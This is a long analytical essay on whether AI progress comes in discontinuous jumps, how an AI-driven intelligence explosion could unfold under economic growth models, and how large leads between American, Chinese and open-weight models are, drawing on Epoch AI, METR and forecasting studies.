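Researchers have since moved away from treating jumps as either real or illusory. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the tasks are scored on a continuous scale. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly from different random starting points. Some networks learned a skill while others of the same size didn't, and the proportion that learned it rose gradually with size.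 So a skill can be nearly all-or-nothing in any one model even though the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly with size.

### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure overall progress by combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique borrowed from education, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's capability, C, together with each benchmark's difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a steepness, a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

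score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The calculation doesn't use dates or computing power, so it doesn't force progress to follow a straight line over time.

The best score has risen at a nearly steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this feature have improved by only 6 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose at about 15 points a year.

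Was the arrival of reasoning models a jump? AI Impacts' method gives an estimate from Epoch AI's table:

1. The record rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024), or about 3 points a year.
2. In September 2024, o1-mini reached 136.6. At the old rate, that gain of 6.6 points would have taken 2.2 years.
3. Only twelve weeks had passed, so o1-mini was about two years early.

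This estimate depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which could be as low as 120.8. In that case, the old rate was about 7 points a year and o1-mini was only about eight months early. Even the biggest later step, from o1-mini to o1 in December 2024, was only about two months ahead of the 14-point trend, well within the margin of error.

The index therefore has one modest break followed by a faster trend, much like the pattern Grace noticed. The gain also spread quickly, and by January 2025 DeepSeek and Google had released reasoning models too.

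AI Impacts counted only discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, which at the present rate would be a jump of 140 points. The record rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, a period in which language models went from answering questions to doing much of the programming at some companies. AI could easily transform the economy without meeting the ten-year standard, which was designed for technologies such as ships and pyramids. Because AI is advancing so fast, a jump worth one or two years of progress also deserves attention.

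Comparing old and new values of the index can also produce a false jump. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a new statistical method in November 2026. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, now gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and the best model 174. The new method probably explains some of the difference between that 174 and Claude Fable 5's earlier score of 162.

### A step or a bend?

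Steady progress across the whole field can hide an acceleration at one company. In Epoch AI's table, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to June 2026. Growth in the field's top score didn't speed up much because Anthropic began the second period about three points behind that score.

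METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has also studied Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on a benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

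In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump, in which Anthropic's progress stepped up with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first, and developers usually get the data that distinguishes them before outsiders do.

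### How a smooth index can hide a sudden benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score when the test launched in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

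The 62.7% is the fairest score to compare because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The difference of 37 percentage points would be due to the harness, not a better model.

Claude Opus 5 was in line with the trend on Epoch AI's index, even though going from 0.5% to 30.2% in a few months looks like a clear break. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the index and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. At 14 points a year, that 6.6-point gain should take a little under six months, and the two models came out five and a half months apart.

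The formula for benchmark scores reproduces the two Claude scores on ARC-AGI-3 if difficulty is set to about 163 and steepness to about 0.67. On that curve, four models spaced 6.6 points apart on the index would score about 0.006%, 0.5% (Opus 4.6), 30% (Opus 5) and 97%. Two results can't establish that ARC-AGI-3 follows this curve, but they are enough to show that the rise in its scores doesn't require a jump in general capability.

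Epoch AI makes the same point about steep benchmarks in general, where a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Most benchmarks become too easy to be useful within one to three years.

An index that averages many tests can hide a jump in the one skill that matters, so a jump on a single benchmark may be real even if the index rises smoothly. For example, an index made mostly of mathematics and trivia would barely move if a model suddenly became able to run a company but improved only slightly at those subjects.

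### METR's time horizons and real work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every four months in recent years. By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, so a jump beyond that point would have been very hard to see.

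Measuring progress in time horizons also distorts the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if underlying ability improved steadily, the measured horizon would rise in a burst as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

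In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

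Tests of ordinary work also show slower progress. In the same month, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks a model can handle is growing far more slowly than benchmark charts suggest, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He used little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his conclusion may not hold for that company, where METR found the clearest acceleration.

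### Two readings of a smooth trend

Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because so many people are trying to increase it. If someone can build a very valuable AI product this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year that was still worth selling. If a simple change made an AI product ten times better, a company would already have found it. This competition also leaves few large gains for one team to find alone.

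*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two situations in which this reasoning fails. The first is when a field is neglected. Few people were working on powered flight, for example, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The second is when a technology doesn't work at all until every part is in place, as with a nuclear bomb. AI is hardly neglected, since it is now among the best-funded fields in the world, so the disagreement is about whether it is the second kind of technology.

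Yudkowsky thinks AI capability might arrive in jumps. He also argues that a smooth trend would not be very reassuring, because people often discover the measure that makes progress look smooth only in hindsight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes all of society.

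Christiano's main answer is that abilities often jump suddenly as a side effect when nobody is trying to improve them. He explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans this way, and contrasts it with AI, where companies work directly on usefulness. His argument is persuasive for abilities that customers pay for, but less so for abilities that companies avoid selling or don't know how to test, such as deceiving people or planning over several years.

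The transatlantic flight of 1919 fits parts of both views. Planes improved gradually, as Christiano would expect, but Atlantic crossings became possible suddenly, once a plane's range passed the threshold set by the width of the ocean. Anyone who had followed the range of aircraft could have predicted roughly when this would happen, because that width was known. Nobody knows where the corresponding thresholds are for AI, or whether there are any.

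The two men did agree in 2021 on one test, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano at first said less than 4%, then about 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for this, but it is one event. He gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a neutral observer should only double the weight they give Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. A Google DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold the year before, so a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's theory requires. Christiano was wrong mainly about the timing.

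The smooth rise of Epoch AI's index is even weaker evidence, because both men could have expected it. If Christiano's view made a smooth rise 95% likely and Yudkowsky's made it 70% likely, seeing one would multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by less than 1.4.

A better test would plot usefulness against capability rather than time. Researchers could choose a set of real jobs in advance, weight them by economic value, and record what share each new model can do to a professional standard. Christiano's view predicts that the share will climb over many ordinary steps in the index, perhaps from 5% to 15% to 30%. Yudkowsky's view allows it to stay near zero for a long time and then rise most of the way to 100% in a single step. The jobs would have to be varied, because performance on any one of them could rise as abruptly as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

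Epoch AI's office tasks are a small version of such a test, and the models are still below the standard. If the models reach it gradually, job by job, while the index keeps rising at its usual pace, Yudkowsky's reading will become much harder to defend. If the result favours him, people will have far less time to respond, because the evidence for a sudden threshold would be an AI that had already crossed it.

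## Could AI that does AI research set off an explosion?

Progress could also speed up without any single jump, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. Their early contributions were small. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built on its language models, had found methods that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. A gain like that helps the next one come slightly sooner. Whether such gains grow into an explosion or shrink over time depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

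### The standard model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research drives economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, shows how recent writers have applied the model to AI. In the AI version, the main quantity, A, is software efficiency, the amount of AI labour that one unit of computing power supplies. If a better method lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, A doubles.

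1. Research labour equals computing power times software efficiency: L = C × A. This assumes that AI can do everything a human researcher does.
2. Software efficiency improves at the rate dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
3. λ, which is at most 1, captures the loss from parallel work, since researchers duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.
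4. β captures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.
5. Replacing L with C × A and holding C fixed gives dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β.

The percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, or kA^(p−1), so it rises with A whenever p is above 1. That happens when λ/β > 1. This ratio is the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When it exceeds 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI researchers to more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

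In the two cases below, the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 0.71 times when p is 1.5 and 1.23 times when p is 0.7.

| Doubling of software efficiency | p = 1.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6.0 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 22.4 months |
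| Fifth | 3.0 months | 27.6 months |
| First ten together | 40 months | 30 years |

When p is 1.5, the endless series of doublings takes 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, and at that point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen, since physical limits would stop the process first. When p is 0.7, efficiency grows without end, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

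An exponent just above 1 accelerates progress only mildly. At 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the previous one, and the whole series takes nearly 15 years. The 1.5 case is also quite demanding because λ can't exceed 1, so returns to research must be at least 2.

All of this concerns the quantity of AI labour, so Ord describes the result as a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement. Better efficiency yields more AI research per chip, while better capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. That share matters a lot if the tasks depend on one another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as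 fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But an AI system can't help build its successor until a company has trained it, tested it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he argues that leaving it out was a mistake in earlier models.

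Growth can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero length, fast enough that their total length stays finite. If each round takes half as long as the last, starting from one year, the total is two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

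In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of the engineers who had been regularly doubling computing speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI then runs twice as fast and needs only one year for the next doubling, then half a year for the one after. If this pattern continued, its speed would become infinite after four years.

If each new generation of chips takes at least a month to bring out, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but after that the speed doubles once a month. Growth never becomes infinite, but it is still 4,096-fold a year, so ruling out infinity does little to make the process manageable. Ord himself makes a similar point, that even if AI only sped up the course human researchers would have followed by a factor of ten, each year would bring a decade's progress.

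Growth can be faster than exponential without generation time approaching zero. If a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it outgrows any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord considers this kind of growth the default if gains keep increasing from round to round. He thinks the most plausible path begins with steady progress at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster steady pace and eventually levels off.

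He also concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a runaway process from returns measured over a limited period, because returns can change later. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. This is sensible, since a company could track generation times more easily than it could measure intelligence.

### Estimates of the returns

In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. It is unclear whether a growing supply of AI systems that do research would be enough to offset this difficulty in AI software.

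*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut to estimate the returns to research. If software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. By one estimate, efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of general data. Leading laboratories' staff and chips for experiments have grown at roughly the same rate, so the returns are about 1, which is the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

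That figure is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development. If research input triples each year in every case, these estimates imply returns between 0.4 and 2.1. An explosion driven by software would fizzle at the bottom of that range, while progress would accelerate quickly at the top.

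Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also studied these returns in 2025 and argued that they could allow progress to accelerate once AI can do all of AI research. Their work relies heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues made a year earlier, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and criticized the weak data and badly specified models.

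Past growth may also overstate what software could achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency improved faster for the largest models, at 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm is useful only if a developer has enough computing power to exploit it. Even a brilliant team of AI researchers would then soon run out of improvements it had the hardware to use. A less discouraging explanation for this pattern is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for and found different methods.

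### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If that works well enough, many automated researchers could keep progress going on existing hardware. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a firm raises its ratio of computing power to labour by about σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs are equally important, even an infinite supply of AI researchers would only double a laboratory's effective research effort if it got no more chips. If σ is above 1, adding researchers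 could increase that effort without limit, even with the same chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this affects the condition for an explosion. If the inputs are substitutes, λ still has to exceed β. If they are complements, β has to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. At the boundary, where σ is exactly 1, the returns to research have to be higher than in the substitutes case. For example, they have to exceed 2 if computing power contributes half of research effort.

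To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. They used two methods to measure how strongly the companies shifted their spending in response, and got opposite answers.

When the estimate used raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. When it instead used the number of experiments close in size to the company's leading model, σ was −0.10. Each of those experiments became more expensive even though computation became cheaper, because the leading models grew so quickly. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

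The raw version has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of the leading model should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The other version has an equally serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare.

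Even the one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They call the earlier results on substitution inconclusive and suggest a better test, in which research teams would get randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

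AI might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large experiment. Whitfill and Wu treat the value of small tests as fixed, so their more pessimistic result would matter less if AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions.

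### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of an intelligence explosion driven only by software. Their scenario begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times as much thinking. They guess that the explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

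These figures are ambitious because a year of recent progress includes both better software and more computing power. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency has tripled each year. Together, that makes at least a twelvefold improvement a year, or about 1,700-fold over three years. In the scenario, software alone has to supply that 1,700-fold improvement in under twelve months. That is nearly 11 doublings, compared with about 1.6 from software in an ordinary year. Ten years' progress would be about a sixty-billion-fold improvement.

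In the growth model, if p is 1.5, efficiency can double 11 times in a year as long as the first doubling takes no more than 3.6 months, which is about twice as fast as today. If p is 1.1, the first doubling can take no more than 1.5 months, about five times as fast as today. So the initial boost from automation is at least as important as the later feedback, and a large boost could produce years of progress even if the returns to research are barely above 1. Davidson and Houlden say their results depend on a good deal of guesswork.

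### Chips and factories

Software is one of three feedback loops. In the second, AI improves chip technology by designing better chips or better machines for making them. In the third, AI increases chip production by earning money for new factories and power stations or, eventually, by running the machines that build them.

The speed of each loop depends on what has to happen before one improvement can help produce another. Ord gives a range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around it, to months, for a better pretraining method. Replacing the machines that print the finest circuits on today's chips takes decades. The fastest loops also have the narrowest scope. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around it would probably soon run out of improvements, because the underlying model stays the same.

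A developer can improve its software without anyone else's cooperation. Better chips normally require a designer such as Nvidia, a manufacturer such as the Taiwanese company TSMC, and specialised equipment from the Dutch company ASML. These firms supply many customers. Building more factories and data centres also requires land, electricity, construction workers and investors. Some of these groups can refuse to take part. Local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

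Hanson's argument from interdependence therefore applies much better to the slower loops than to software. If the software loop is strong enough on its own, one company could make a lot of progress before it needed anyone's help. If it is too weak, an explosion would have to depend on an international supply chain, which would give other companies and governments more time to respond.

The loops can also reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues use a model in which each loop has a strength, and progress accelerates when the strengths add up to more than 1. The software and investment loops could together exceed 1 even if neither could alone, though the combined process would be slower than one driven by software alone.

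### How much AI research does AI do?

Most of the figures are self-reported by AI companies, which have the best evidence but also sell the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures.

If AI instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, and the rest took as long as before, progress would speed up by at most 35%. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%, and smaller if checking its work took much time. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace, which is compatible with METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at the company.

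OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This claim, too, rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

Naam, the critic of benchmark charts, is unconvinced that an explosion has begun because he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat. His objection is a serious one, since these tasks are closer than most benchmarks to the work that would have to speed up for an explosion to happen.

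Other figures measure how much companies use AI rather than how much they gain from it. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both companies presumably found the AI useful, since they used so much of it, but the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of good ideas in it.

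The most relevant of the companies' figures may come from Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If that result holds outside the test, people may stop being essential for choosing what to try next.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

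Cunningham and colleagues used some of this evidence to build a test, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity, and the number of index points that better software adds. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

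If returns are 1 and the past relationship between computing power and the index holds, each point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Studies from around February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, hadn't established a clear benefit from AI, and one well-known study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between the two dates. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while reaching 15% would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

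Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates they list, again with research input tripling every year.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
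| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point, which falls short in every row. Engineers' time is also only one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises the total by only about 60%, or 3% a point.

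The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 17% a point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because later models have helped researchers far more than early ones did, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

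Spending on chips could fill some of the gap. At 9% per index point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. If money bought only training compute, a company's budget would have to grow by a little over 6% per index point. Nobody has properly measured how budgets grow with the index, partly because companies pay for most of their research with investors' money.

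Crossing the threshold might bring only a short spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles, then stalls until somebody improves the other. Progress may also be narrow. AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it has no such check for good judgment or skill in an unfamiliar job. An explosion in coding and mathematics could therefore leave much of the economy growing at its usual pace for a while.

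### Forecasts of an acceleration

In August 2025, METR asked a small group of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, and some of them would probably give higher figures now.

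In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to "autonomously build its own successor". He was forecasting automation, and research could become fully automated without becoming much faster.

If Clark's 60% and the 60% from Davidson and Houlden are both right, and Clark's AI is capable enough to start their scenario, the chance of squeezing more than three years of progress into one is about 36%. This is still well above the METR forecasts for a similar acceleration. Someone who thinks research depends mainly on large experiments could accept Clark's 60% and still agree with the superforecasters' 8%.

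## How large are leads today, and what would faster progress make of them?

Faster progress would let one project pull away only if its rivals stayed behind for long enough. So far, leading AI models have rarely stayed ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 was an exception, topping the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 a new model had taken the top place 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

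The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, which makes the race between companies look closer than it was. Epoch AI's count includes changes in which a company's new model replaced its own older one, as often happened. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Judging by the release dates and scores in the same data, it also led from April to November 2025, with four models in a row.

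Some of the leads were also too small to distinguish from measurement error. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. That 0.3-point gap is about a week of progress at 14 points a year, and each score has a margin of error of several points. OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level, at least in their released models.

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

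The gap is larger for Chinese models and for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. These groups overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States.

A lag is the calendar time by which a follower trails the leader. To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds how long ago the best American score was last no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The table combines that result with other estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

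| Follower | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture-assembly test | About 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

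The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gives a similar range of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

The four-month figure may understate how far the open models trail. Epoch AI also found that they were eight points behind on average over the same period, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Estimates differ partly because people measure at different times. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, on the day of its release, matched an American model from only 3.4 months earlier. If there were only one follower and it released such a model every six months, its lag would grow from 3.4 months at each release to 9.4 months just before the next, and would average 6.4 months.

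Newspapers often report the difference in scores instead, which can give a very different impression. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) uses a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 9% a month earlier. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed the best American model at 65 on one index and the best Chinese model at 47, or 28% lower.

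The gap between two models' percentage scores on a benchmark can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose one model is eight points behind another on Epoch AI's index, and both take a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2. When the leader scores 90%, the follower scores about 64%. Once both improve enough that the leader scores 99%, the follower scores 95%, although it is still eight points behind on the index. Lags avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about who is catching up.

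Lags also differ by ability. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released ten weeks later, which rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Amodei was talking about cyber capabilities, so the release doesn't show that he was wrong. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months is at the low end of his range.

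### What keeps followers close

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A lead of six or seven months looks surprisingly small given that advantage.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP, an American think tank, tries to explain this. IFP estimates that sixteen times the computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. That fits other evidence on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13.4 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers make up about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

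The estimate for distillation is much less certain, because it relies on a few experiments such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that they owe their progress to distillation. But people have almost certainly tried it on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a campaign by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

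Followers also benefit from coming later, because they can read published research and skip the methods that failed. Suppliers often serve several laboratories, and a firm that sells a new training dataset to one developer at a high price may sell it to others for much less a few months later. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American laboratories also use largely the same public internet data in the first stage of training.

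Staff moves between the United States and China probably matter less than moves within either country. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. However, the chief executive of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent returned to China from the United States.

### What hides a lead or makes it longer

Most estimates of the lead use models' release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the measured American lead. The two-month figure is a personal estimate, but release dates probably do understate the lead.

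Secrecy can lengthen a lead as well as hide it, because followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made their public models harder to copy by hiding the full reasoning the models go through before answering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures against copying have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

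Programming skill is harder to protect. When customers use Claude to write software, they see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it, without seeing Claude's reasoning. AI research is mostly software work, so rivals may find it easiest to copy the skill that contributes most to an intelligence explosion.

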